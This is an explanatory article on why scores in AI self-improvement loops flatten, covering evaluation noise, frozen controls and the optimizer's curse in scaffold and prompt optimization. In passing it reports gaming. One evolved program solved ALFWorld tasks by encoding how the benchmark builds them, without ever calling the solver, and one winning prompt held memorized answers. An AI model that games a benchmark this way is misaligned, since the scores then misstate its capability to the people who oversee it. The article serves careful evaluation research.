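# How to tell a genuine plateau in AI self-improvement experiments from limits of search budget, noise and test sets

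## What a flattening self-improvement curve can mean

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model (many papers call it a "harness"). Retraining the model's weights is expensive, but the scaffold is only text and code, which a language model can edit. Researchers therefore build systems that try to improve their own scaffolds while the weights stay fixed. The system proposes a change, tries it on some tasks, and keeps it if the score goes up.

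Scores in these experiments usually climb for a while and then flatten. They may flatten because the model cannot improve further, or because of how the experimenters searched or measured, and the plot looks the same in each case.

### One loop, step by step

A self-optimization loop is a procedure that proposes changes to an AI system's own prompt or scaffold, scores them on tasks, and keeps those that score better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran a very simple one. One task was to sort questions into 50 categories by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a date or a person's name, starting from the prompt "Classify the question." In most runs, one small Qwen model was both the solver, which does the tasks, and the proposer, which writes the changes. In each round, the proposer read the current prompt, a description of the task and four inputs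 the solver got wrong, then wrote four new versions of the prompt.

In this invented example, the loop scores each prompt on 40 questions and keeps the best one. The starting prompt gets 20 right and is the first incumbent, the prompt that a rewrite must beat to replace it. The four rewrites, called candidates, get 18, 23, 26 and 21, so the one with 26 becomes the incumbent. In the next round, the proposer works from this new prompt and its mistakes, and the candidates get 24, 19, 27 and 22, so the incumbent changes again. The best candidate in the third round gets 26, so the loop keeps the incumbent, and no candidate in the next ten rounds beats 27.

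The 40 questions are the selection set, and a prompt's result on them is its selection score. A careful experimenter also has a held-out set of examples that play no part in proposing or choosing changes. Hu and Tang set aside 600 such examples for each task. The held-out gain is the improvement over the starting version on the held-out set.

More elaborate systems rewrite code as well as prompts, keep many versions at once, or use a stronger model as the proposer. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the standard loop that covers most of them. The proposer receives a growing history of versions, scores and logs, and adds a few candidates each round. At the end, the loop returns the version with the highest score on the search tasks. This final selection causes most of the difficulty in interpreting the curves.

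### Three curves from one run

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) published every candidate's score in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, so their run is useful to examine closely. GPT-5.4 served as the agent, searching documents and writing reports with citations, and GPT-5.5 rewrote its prompts. The selection set had 24 tasks, with a reward between 0 and 1 that depended largely on language-model judges. The budget was 240 rollouts, each a single run of the agent on one task.

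| Rollouts spent | New candidate's selection score | Best so far | Held-out score (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.702 |
| 60 | 0.725 | 0.725 | not measured |
| 90 | 0.795 | 0.795 | not measured |
| 120 | 0.867 | 0.867 | not measured |
| 156 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.781 |
| 186 | 0.805 | 0.874 | not measured |
| 216 | 0.840 | 0.874 | not measured |

Papers plot one or more of these three columns. The candidate scores go up and down. The best-so-far curve is the highest selection score up to each point, so it can only rise or stay level. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) proves this for loops that score a candidate once and store the result, and notes that the leader's score is biased upward because it is a maximum over the whole history. A best-so-far curve on a bounded score has to flatten eventually, regardless of how the underlying system changes.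 Even an unchanged system, scored repeatedly by a noisy judge, would give a curve that rises and levels off. This is the reason for using frozen controls, which are unchanged systems put through the same evaluations.

The held-out column has two entries because Lumer and colleagues scored only the starting version and the chosen one on held-out tasks. The selection score rose by 0.202 and the held-out score by 0.079, so the selection score overstated the gain by 0.123. They attribute this to choosing a winner on few tasks with a noisy judge. The winning prompt contained memorized answers to training questions, but the gain on those questions was only 0.090, so memorization does not explain the gap.

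The flat stretch in this run covers more than a third of the budget, from rollout 156 to 240, but the search tested and rejected only two candidates in that time. The last gain before it, from 0.867 to 0.874, equals about a sixth of the full reward for one task, so one could equally say that the curve went flat at rollout 120. Nobody knows where the held-out curve levelled off.

A curve can also rise again after a flat stretch. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) let an agent edit its own code for 15 iterations, at a cost of about $7,000. On 50 software-repair tasks, the agent scored 0.47 at iteration 9, then 0.46, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.27 over the next four iterations, and 0.53 at iteration 14. Anyone who stopped the run after iteration 13 could have reported a plateau at 0.47. But the rise from 0.47 to 0.53 is a difference of only three tasks, so it is weak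 evidence of progress.

### Four explanations of a flat stretch

A curve may flatten because the solver has reached its model ceiling, the best held-out performance that any scaffold in the search space could get from that fixed solver. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that such a ceiling forces the curve to flatten if expected performance never falls from one round to the next. If the weights W cap performance at V\*(W), expected performance is a non-decreasing sequence with an upper bound, so it converges to a limit L ≤ V\*(W). The proof does not show that L equals V\*(W), so the curve can settle well below the ceiling.

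That seems to have happened in a second experiment by Robeyns and colleagues, where their agent barely improved on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They labelled the flat curve "Agent Framework Saturation", and in their safety discussion they took it as a sign that systems which change only their scaffolds have limits. But the agent averaged 76% across the two tests, while o3-mini, one of the models inside it, scores 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science when used alone at its high reasoning setting. A scaffold that passed each question to o3-mini at that setting and returned the answer should have done better. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added components interfered with the model's reasoning.

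A flat stretch can also mean that the search budget was too small, whether in candidates, evaluations, tokens, money or time. Improvements quickly become rare. In Hu and Tang's runs, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and the task. At the 4% rate, if rewrites are independent, a loop that tries four per round has about a one in five chance of going ten rounds without a real improvement. How a loop uses its budget also matters. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a related loop in which a language model rewrites training code to lower a score. The best-so-far curve was nearly flat for about 500 experiments and ended near 0.956, but another search method reached 0.934 in the same setting.

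A curve can also flatten because the evaluation is noisy and a lucky candidate was selected. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, though they differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out examples. In the invented loop above, the prompt with 27 correct answers might average only 24 on sets of this size and have scored high by luck. A candidate that averages 26 is better but may well lose to it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their data fit it, although they did not isolate the mechanism.

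Finally, the test may be saturated or faulty. Headroom is the gap between the current score and the highest score that can validly be achieved on the test. When Hu and Tang ran the prompt optimizer GEPA on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the solver already scored 95%, and GEPA did not improve it. Faulty tasks also reduce headroom, but the loss is harder to see. Robeyns and colleagues also tested whether their agent could locate definitions in code, and its score stayed between 0.31 and 0.43 throughout the run. They attribute this to the data, because some of the definitions were in external libraries that weren't installed. On such a test, a score of 0.4 may leave much less headroom than it appears to.

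These causes can apply at the same time. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, used 10 more to choose among them, and tested the chosen scaffold on the remaining 34. The average score across three models on those 34 tasks was 63.2 both before and after evolution. Wang and colleagues list several possible reasons. The remaining failures may be due to the model, or changing the scaffold may have little effect on scores because a shell tool and a basic prompt are enough for most solvable tasks. Current models may not yet be good at revising a whole scaffold. Developers may also have already optimized the models for this benchmark in training.

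The experiment's small size could also explain the flat curve. Ten tasks are few for choosing a winner, and with 34 tasks, each one is worth 2.9 points. If several causes are flattening the curve, removing one may not change it, so a failed remedy is poor evidence that the model has reached its ceiling.

### Rising curves without improvement

A loop's own scores can also rise when held-out accuracy does not. Hu and Tang restarted their loop from a competent prompt, with the newer Qwen3.5-4B as solver and proposer and only 16 selection items. The loop's own scores rose by 12.5 points on question sorting and 14.1 on sorting bank customers' messages, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 selection items, its own scores rose by 5.4 and 3.3 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8.

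Ding and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger systems. They looked at 15 combinations of model, benchmark and method with a statistically significant gain on the search tasks, excluding ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores. In 13 of the 15, the gain was smaller on held-out tasks than on the search tasks, and in 4, the evolved scaffold did worse on held-out tasks than the starting scaffold.

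On ALFWorld, a much stronger proposer wrote a 503-line program for one very small solver that solved every search task without calling the solver at all. The program was also close to perfect on the held-out tasks, because it encoded the way the benchmark builds its tasks. So a held-out score can really improve without measuring what the solver can do.

Rising curves often reflect real improvement. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained an average of 7.9 points in validation accuracy and 5.2 points in test accuracy, so about two thirds of the apparent gain carried over to new examples.

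### What counts as a genuine plateau

In a genuine plateau, held-out performance stays within a stated margin when the budget is multiplied, and the test has enough resolution and headroom to show a gain larger than that margin. Resolution is the smallest true difference that an evaluation of a given size can reliably detect, and it depends on the standard error of the scores.

Suppose a team sets a margin of 2 points, below which it will count a gain as flat, then triples its search budget and sees held-out accuracy rise from 71.0% to 71.8%. This is a plateau if the test can detect a 2-point change and valid scores can reach 95%. A test with only 34 tasks would be too small to support that conclusion. The team has to set the margin before seeing the result because almost any curve is flat within some margin. It has to multiply the budget because good changes become rare, so searching 10%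 more would often find nothing even without a plateau.

The definition of a genuine plateau doesn't specify a cause. Scores may have reached the model ceiling, or this proposer may have stopped finding improvements. A plateau is always relative to a solver, a search space, a budget and a test, and changing any one of them can end it.

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a curve that flattened because of a limited budget. The model GLM-5.3 wrote and revised programs that play strategy games against a fixed pool of archived human programs. In the game Miracle, its best program stalled at rank 26, but with three times the budget the model produced one that reached rank 19. In a separate run at the original budget, the model learned from replays of other players' matches instead of its own and reached rank 15. Tripling the budget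 made no difference in two other games, so the results there are better candidates for a genuine plateau, though only for that model learning from its own matches.

Wang and colleagues found that scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, varied with both the search space and the solver. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 without revising its scaffold, 59.3 when it could revise only its memory during play, and 77.5 when it could also write itself tools and skills. GPT-5.6 Terra, with that same freedom and the same number of actions, scored 38.2. Scaffold changes helped Opus 4.8 substantially here, though they gave no average gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. The comparison is loose because the ARC-AGI-3 models were newer and each game got its own revisions, but it shows that a plateau on one test implies little about another.

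What to spend money on next depends on why the curve flattened. A search that stopped early needs more candidates or a better proposer, a noisy evaluation needs more tasks and repeated runs, and an overused or faulty test needs replacing. Paying for a better model makes sense only if the current one has reached its limit, which is the hardest of the four explanations to establish.

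## Measuring how small a gain the evaluation can detect

The easiest way to check a flat curve is to calculate the smallest gain the evaluation can detect. This requires no new experiments, only the number of tasks and the pattern of right and wrong answers. If a real gain is smaller than the evaluation can detect, the curve may still look flat.

### The error in a single score

Suppose a version of an agent has an average chance p of solving a task of a certain kind. Each task scores 1 or 0, and such a score has variance p(1−p). Accuracy is the mean of n of these scores, so if the tasks are independent its variance is p(1−p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

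SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

With 60 tasks and an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/60), or 6.5 points. About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from 37% to 63%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies the formula by treating the tasks as a random draw from a much larger population of similar ones. The formula also requires the draws to be independent, which they often aren't. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. The simple formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP, but Miller found 1.34 after allowing for this grouping. Agent benchmarks that take many tasks from one code repository may have the same problem.

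### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

Judging a gain requires the standard error of the difference between two scores. If the incumbent and the candidate were tested on different sets of 60 tasks, the variances of their scores would add, and the standard error of the difference would be about 9.1 points. But loops usually test both versions on the same tasks. The difficulty of those tasks then shifts both scores in the same direction, so much of the error cancels.

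On each task, the difference between the two scores is +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if they agree. Let q be the share of tasks on which they disagree and d the average difference, which is the gain. The square of each difference is 1 on the tasks where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average is q. A variance is the average square minus the squared average, which here is q − d². The standard error of the gain is therefore:

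SE = √((q − d²)/n)

For example, an incumbent solves 30 of 60 tasks and a candidate solves 34. The candidate alone solves 8, the incumbent alone solves 4, and they agree on the other 48. Then q is 0.2, d is 0.067, and the standard error is 5.7 points instead of 9.1. The gain of 6.7 points is only 1.2 standard errors. If each of the 12 disagreements were a fair coin toss, as a sign test assumes, a split at least this uneven would occur 39% of the time.

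This calculation needs the result on every task, but many papers publish only totals. For those papers, a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) can provide an estimate. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to p(1−p) when the two models had similar accuracy p. By that rule, a q of 0.2 is typical of systems that solve about 72% of tasks. Much of the disagreement comes from randomness in the answers, so the same system can solve a task on one try and fail it on the next.

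### From standard error to resolution

By convention, researchers accept a gain as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which limits false alarms to 5%. If the true gain were exactly that large, half of all measurements would fall short of the threshold. To catch it 80% of the time, the true gain has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in all. Setting d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

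n = 2.80² × (q − d²)/d²

Detecting a 3-point gain with q at 0.2 requires 7.85 × 0.1991/0.0009, or about 1,740 tasks. Solving the same formula for the gain gives the smallest gain a test of fixed size can detect. These figures assume one attempt per task and are approximate for the smallest tests.

| Tasks | Standard error of one score at 50% (points) | Standard error of a paired gain, q = 0.2 (points) | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time (points) |
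|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 19 |
| 60 | 6.5 | 5.8 | 15 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,740 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 3,920 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

On 60 tasks, a true gain of 3 points would pass the significance threshold only about 8% of the time. Miller's similar example, with a smaller variance of 1/9, needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point gain. A change that affects few tasks is easier to measure. If the two versions disagree on only 5% of tasks, about 430 tasks are enough to detect the same gain, but randomness in the solver's answers often keeps the disagreement rate q well above 5%.

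### Three kinds of noise

Repeating an experiment reduces only the noise that varies between the repetitions. In a self-improvement experiment, noise comes from three places: which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, chance within each attempt at a task, and differences between whole self-improvement runs. Suppose a team carries out R runs, and each final version attempts the same n tasks K times. The variance of the average score is then roughly:

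V(tasks)/n + V(attempts)/(nKR) + V(runs)/R

Adding tasks reduces the first two terms, while adding attempts per task reduces only the second. The third term, which comes from differences between runs, shrinks only when the team repeats the entire self-improvement process from the start.

**Task noise** doesn't show on the curve, because every point uses the same questions. Wang makes this point about training curves, and it applies equally to self-improvement curves. If a benchmark happens to favour one version, it does so at every checkpoint, so a smooth curve can have a large error as an estimate of performance on new tasks. Task noise can be ignored only if the benchmark's tasks are the only ones that matter.

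Attempt noise is often the largest part of the error in a paired comparison, and when it is, averaging several attempts per question helps a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a difference between two typical models has to reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, making ten attempts per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but on the same assumptions, no number of attempts would lower it below about 6.6.

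With a fixed number of attempts, it is also better to add new tasks than to repeat old ones. Suppose the variance is 0.2, with 0.16 coming from attempts and 0.04 from tasks. Detecting a 3-point gain then takes about 1,740 tasks with one attempt each, or 520 tasks with eight attempts each, which raises the number of attempts per version from 1,740 to 4,160. Repeats are mainly useful when the benchmark has no more tasks.

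Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to remove attempt noise, because this can change the score and increase the task noise. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents with ten passes through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified for each setting. Scores still varied at temperature zero, with a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points, and one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Over all the settings, the gap between the best and worst of ten identical passes ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

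If the standard deviation between passes is 1.5 points, then by the usual power calculation, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 passes per version and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. These counts apply only to detecting a gain on the same 500 tasks.

**Run noise** matters when the claim is about a method, such as "this loop stops improving after ten rounds", rather than one finished scaffold. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured it with 1,030 independent runs of seven methods that improve prompts, memories or scaffolds around fixed models. They scored each result many times to separate attempt noise from real differences between runs. After removing attempt noise, they found that the standard deviation between runs of the same method ranged from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and benchmark.

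They also collected 171 results from nine papers, in which the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only 6 were averaged over more than one self-improvement run. Detecting a true lead of 3.4 points would take about 5 runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench.

A large test set cannot make up for having only one run of each method. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a very small p-value from comparing two single runs correctly describes those runs but doesn't establish that the methods behind them differ.

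### Frozen controls

Formulas cover only the noise that someone thought to include. A frozen control measures the noise directly, because any rise or fall in an unchanged system's scores is noise.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, used a frozen control to audit a different kind of self-improvement, in which a model trains its weights on its own answers. They first tested the untrained model, Qwen3-8B, twice on the same 200 math problems, taking one answer per problem at temperature zero. On the second test, it appeared to have lost the ability to solve 9 problems and learned to solve 6. If the model had been trained between the tests, a researcher might have concluded that training made it lose more abilities than it gained.

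The net change of −1.5 points is smaller than its standard error. The two tests disagreed on 15 of 200 problems, so q is 0.075 and the paired formula gives a standard error of 1.9 points. The lists of lost and learned problems are more misleading than the total. When Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem, one "lost" problem had a success rate of 90% both times, and one "learned" problem had fallen from 13% to 2%. When they counted a change only if the success rate moved clearly past one half, the untrained model lost one problem and learned none.

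Researchers usually blame such flips at temperature zero on batching. A server processes many requests together, and the rounding in its arithmetic can depend on how it groups them. A tiny difference may change one word and then everything after it. Xu and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on the same 200 problems with 64 requests in progress at once, then twice with one request at a time. The number of problems that flipped between right and wrong fell from 16 to 4. Batching was therefore the main cause, but 2% of the results still changed with one request at a time, perhaps because the server was also handling other customers' requests.

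A frozen control is also a noisy measurement, and a single one can mislead. Xu and colleagues wanted to count the problems that a model solved after training but had never solved in 128 attempts before it. When they retested the untrained model, it solved 7 of 25 previously unsolved problems, getting each right only once. Requiring at least two correct answers per problem removed all seven, so the false-gain rate appeared to be zero.

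But the study included eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, which allowed 110 before-and-after comparisons. Across these, the stricter rule still had a false-gain rate of 5.8%. One self-training method had scored 4.8%, which would look like real progress if the false-gain rate were zero, but is below the rate for the untrained model. Four evaluations would have been too few to estimate that rate reliably, since different sets of four gave estimates between 2.2% and 9.8%. The estimate stabilized to within 2 percentage points only with nine evaluations.

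The control also has to match the experiment's design. On a larger set of 1,163 problems, the untrained model appeared to lose 5 problems when Xu and colleagues compared two evaluations, but a median of 8 when they gave it four checkpoints, as many as the trained models had.

The same control works for scaffolds, because it doesn't depend on what the loop changes. Much of the data for it can come from existing runs. Every self-improvement run begins by scoring the starting version, so ten runs on the same tasks and settings already contain ten frozen evaluations. The noise must still be measured separately for each benchmark. Xu and colleagues used one family of models and short math answers, while an agent may take dozens of steps. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts by the same agent often diverge within the first few percent of their text. If a loop keeps the best of many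 scores, its control needs the same selection step, because selection alone inflates scores.

### When runs diverge and tasks get harder

A frozen system never accumulates changes, so testing it cannot show how much self-improvement runs diverge. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied this divergence in agents that write lessons into a text memory after each task and consult them later. They tested two of these methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three sets of web-browsing tasks, with three runs per setting.

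In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs with memory than between runs without it. On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. One cause was visible in the memories. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated driving distances from the straight-line distance between two points. Some of these answers passed, so the agent saved this method as a lesson. The earlier a run happened to save it, the more often the agent used it afterwards.

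The evidence that memory increases the variance is moderate. A fair coin would come up heads at least 17 times in 24 about 3% of the time, but these comparisons aren't independent, because both methods share baselines. A standard deviation from three runs is also very imprecise. With two other models, ReasoningBank increased the variance in only 7 of 12 and 5 of 12 comparisons. All the models' results varied substantially between runs, with or without memory.

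Task order had a larger effect. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 browsing tasks, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order. That gain is not significant with three runs each (p = 0.23) or with six (p = 0.07). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks in two ways, the agent with memory averaged 4.5 points below the agent without it. The agent without memory treats each task separately, so reordering should not change its expected score. On a second benchmark, VisualWebArena, however, ReasoningBank kept its small advantage. Better information for writing memories recovered 31% of the performance lost through shuffling, and the rest remains unexplained.

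The usual task order runs roughly from easy to hard, perhaps because the people who wrote the benchmark began with simple tasks. In parts of WebArena, the success rate of the agent without memory fell from around 75% to below 40% after about 150 tasks, entirely because the tasks got harder.

An order like this can distort the curve of an agent that learns as it goes. Without learning, an agent might solve 70, 65, 60, 55 and 50% of five successive blocks of tasks. If learning adds 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, the agent solves 70% of every block, and the curve is flat although the agent has improved by 20 points. If learning stops after the third block, the curve turns downward, and an observer might conclude that the memory has become harmful. Tasks that get easier would make an unchanged agent appear to learn.

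A frozen control run on the same task sequence reveals changes in task difficulty, and subtracting its curve leaves the effect of learning. Several shuffled orders are still necessary because the order also affects what the agent learns. Loops that score every version on one fixed set of tasks avoid the changing difficulty, but not the other kinds of noise.

### What a flat stretch can rule out

Some improvements are too small for a loop to recognize. Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills, which are short text instructions for an agent, and tried each one 16 times on ten Terminal-Bench tasks. The estimated success rate from using the best available skill on each task rose from 49.2% with one skill to 61.8% with 100. Much of that rise would appear even if all the skills were equally good, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. After they subtracted this effect, about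 3 percentage points remained.

In a second pool of skills, choosing between two skills after one attempt with each picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. A loop that chose this way could stop improving for a long time even when better candidates were available.

A flat stretch in a curve is no evidence against gains smaller than the evaluation can detect, and the table above gives the limits for any particular curve. With 60 tasks and a q of 0.2, a measured change of zero is compatible with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 11. Five real improvements of 2 points each would add up to 10 points, and the evaluation would still miss the total more than half the time. A team making one attempt per task would need around 3,900 tasks to support a claim that performance has stayed within 2 points.

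## How choosing the best score creates false gains and false plateaus

The error formulas so far are for comparing two versions chosen in advance. But a self-optimization loop scores dozens of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, which usually reflects luck as well as quality. This selection can make a curve rise when nothing has improved, or keep it flat while the loop rejects better candidates.

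### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen one is too high on average. If three options have the same true value and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. The excess is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

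*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the average error of the chosen estimate is never negative. If A is the option with the highest estimate and B is the option that is truly best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most B's. A's error is therefore at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so A's error averages zero or more.

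The bias shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated how fast after learning of a mistake in their simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54, and at two standard deviations it is 0.21. The original paper had given 0.22 and 0.05, so the bias shrinks more slowly than it first seemed. It is largest when the candidates are about equally good, which is also when a loop has the least to gain from choosing among them.

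### A rise and a plateau from noise alone

In a hypothetical loop whose rewrites have no effect, every candidate has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 tasks, and the candidates' errors are independent. The standard error of one score is 6.5 points, as in the previous section. Multiplying it by the expected maximum of n standard normal draws gives the average height of the best-so-far curve above 50% after n candidates.

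| Candidates scored | Expected maximum (standard errors) | Average best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 54% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 60% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 62% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 66% |

The best of 20 candidates looks about 12 points better than it is, and the best of 40 about 14 points better. On a plot, this inflation would look like good early progress followed by a plateau.

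A single run looks even more like a plateau than the average does, because its curve moves in steps, rising only about three times in 40 candidates. Since all the candidates are equally good, the best of the 40 is as likely to be among the first 20 as among the last 20, so at least half of these runs show no rise from candidate 20 to candidate 40. By the same argument, at least one run in five stays flat from candidate 20 to candidate 100. A noisier test makes the curve climb higher before it flattens, but it doesn't change these proportions.

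Real candidates are scored on the same tasks, so part of their error is shared and doesn't help one beat another. If any two candidates' scores have correlation ρ, the winner's average advantage is multiplied by √(1−ρ). Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, that the variance of the difference is close to p(1−p), corresponds to a correlation of about one half. The best of 20 would then look about 8.5 points too good, and the best of 40 about 10. Rewrites of a single prompt may share even more of their error.

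*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) ran an experiment close to this thought experiment with real models. Small Qwen2.5 models answered questions at a temperature of 0.7 while a loop rewrote their prompts, and no large improvement was available. The loop kept any rewrite that scored better on the same 40 questions. It accepted 13 to 21 rewrites per run, but 72 to 100% of them brought no improvement on 120 separate questions. The most fragile model lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in their pre-registered ones.

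So many accepted changes would be surprising in a loop that stores the incumbent's score, because pure noise produces only six or seven new highs in 1,000 candidates. The loop in *PACE* apparently rescored the incumbent each round, which gives every later candidate a new chance to win by luck.

Evolutionary searches over code have the same problem. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), a search combined small code-writing models into pipelines and tested the pipelines on 25 problems per generation, so solving one more problem by luck raised a score by 4 points. Averaging five repeated runs lowered the scores of the main configurations by 5 to 7%. The pipeline that did best on retesting did not come from the run with the highest score during the search.

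The bias can also be small. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on math and law questions. The winning prompt scored 1.0 to 3.1 points above a weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts, depending on the subject and the search method, but part of that difference may be a real advantage of the winner. In a cleaner comparison, they chose the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Its score was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used all the questions for both purposes.

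Even a mild bias sometimes leads to a bad choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches over the settings of machine-learning algorithms and found that in about 10% of cases, the settings that looked best did worse on new data than the default or the first settings tried.

### How much of a measured gain is real

The pure-noise example assumes that no candidate is better than any other. Hu and Tang drop that assumption and model a loop whose candidates differ in quality. In each round, the loop measures every candidate's gain over the incumbent, and the measurement for candidate k has three parts:

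measured gain = Δₖ + c + ηₖ

Δₖ is the true gain, c is an error that affects all candidates in the round equally, and ηₖ is the candidate's own error. The shared error arises because all candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent's score is 3 points too high, that alone makes every candidate's measured gain 3 points too low. In the model, all three parts are independent and normally distributed. The table lists the remaining symbols, with example values for a loop that scores four rewrites on 16 tasks.

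| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μ | average true gain of the candidates | −9 points |
| s | standard deviation of their true gains | 7 points |
| e | standard deviation of a candidate's own error | 6.8 points |
| σ | standard deviation of measured gains within a round, √(s² + e²) | 9.8 points |
| h² | shrinkage factor, s²/(s² + e²) | 0.51 |
| K | candidates per round | 4 |
| κ | expected maximum of K standard normal draws | 1.03 |

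The shared error cannot affect which candidate wins. On average, the winner's measured gain is σκ above the average of its round, and the fraction h² of that advantage is real. The rest is luck, so the measured gain exceeds the true gain by:

overstatement = (1 − h²)σκ + E[c]

E[c] is the average shared error. It is zero when the loop draws new tasks each round, but it can differ from zero when the loop reuses tasks.

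In the example, the winner measures 10.1 points above the average rewrite, of which 5.2 points are real and 4.9 are luck. Because the average rewrite is 9 points worse than the incumbent, the winner typically measures about 1 point better than the incumbent but is actually almost 4 points worse. With 256 tasks, e falls to 1.7 points and the part due to luck falls to 0.4. The typical winner then measures 1.6 points below the incumbent, and the loop usually rejects it. The example's μ and s are close to the values Hu and Tang estimated for their smallest model on one task after the first round.

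If the rewrites differ by only about 1 point in true quality, 98% of the winner's apparent advantage on 16 tasks is luck. More tasks help by reducing e, and more varied candidates help by increasing s. But writing more candidates of the same kind raises κ, which increases the overstatement.

The formula covers every round's winner, including those the loop rejects. The overstatement is larger among accepted changes. If a single rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the rewrite will look better 16% of the time. On average in those cases, the measured gain is 7.6 points too high, so the log shows a 2.6-point improvement instead of a 5-point loss.

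Hu and Tang checked the model against their data in two ways. First, they scored all the candidates of some runs on 600 held-out items and simulated selection on subsets of those items. When selection used 16 items, only 1 to 51% of the winner's measured advantage over its round carried over to the remaining items, depending on the model and task. The formula's shrinkage factor differed from the observed fraction by 0.064 on average.

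They then looked at 72 changes that ordinary loops had accepted in their first round, using values of μ and s from earlier pilot runs. With 16 selection items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. Its errors on single tasks could be large, such as 12.9 points observed against 7.0 predicted. The model therefore estimates the typical overstatement reasonably well but cannot correct an individual curve.

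### The size of the false gains

Hu and Tang's main experiment measured what happens over whole runs. They wrote down their hypotheses and design before the first run, then let Qwen2.5 models rewrite their own instructions for 20 rounds, with eight random seeds per setting. The tasks were TREC (the question sorting described earlier), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages) and GSM8K (grade-school math). The proposer drew its examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the evaluation without giving the proposer more information.

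The table shows the held-out gain and the inflation, which is the final version's selection score minus its held-out score. All values are in points.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
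| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
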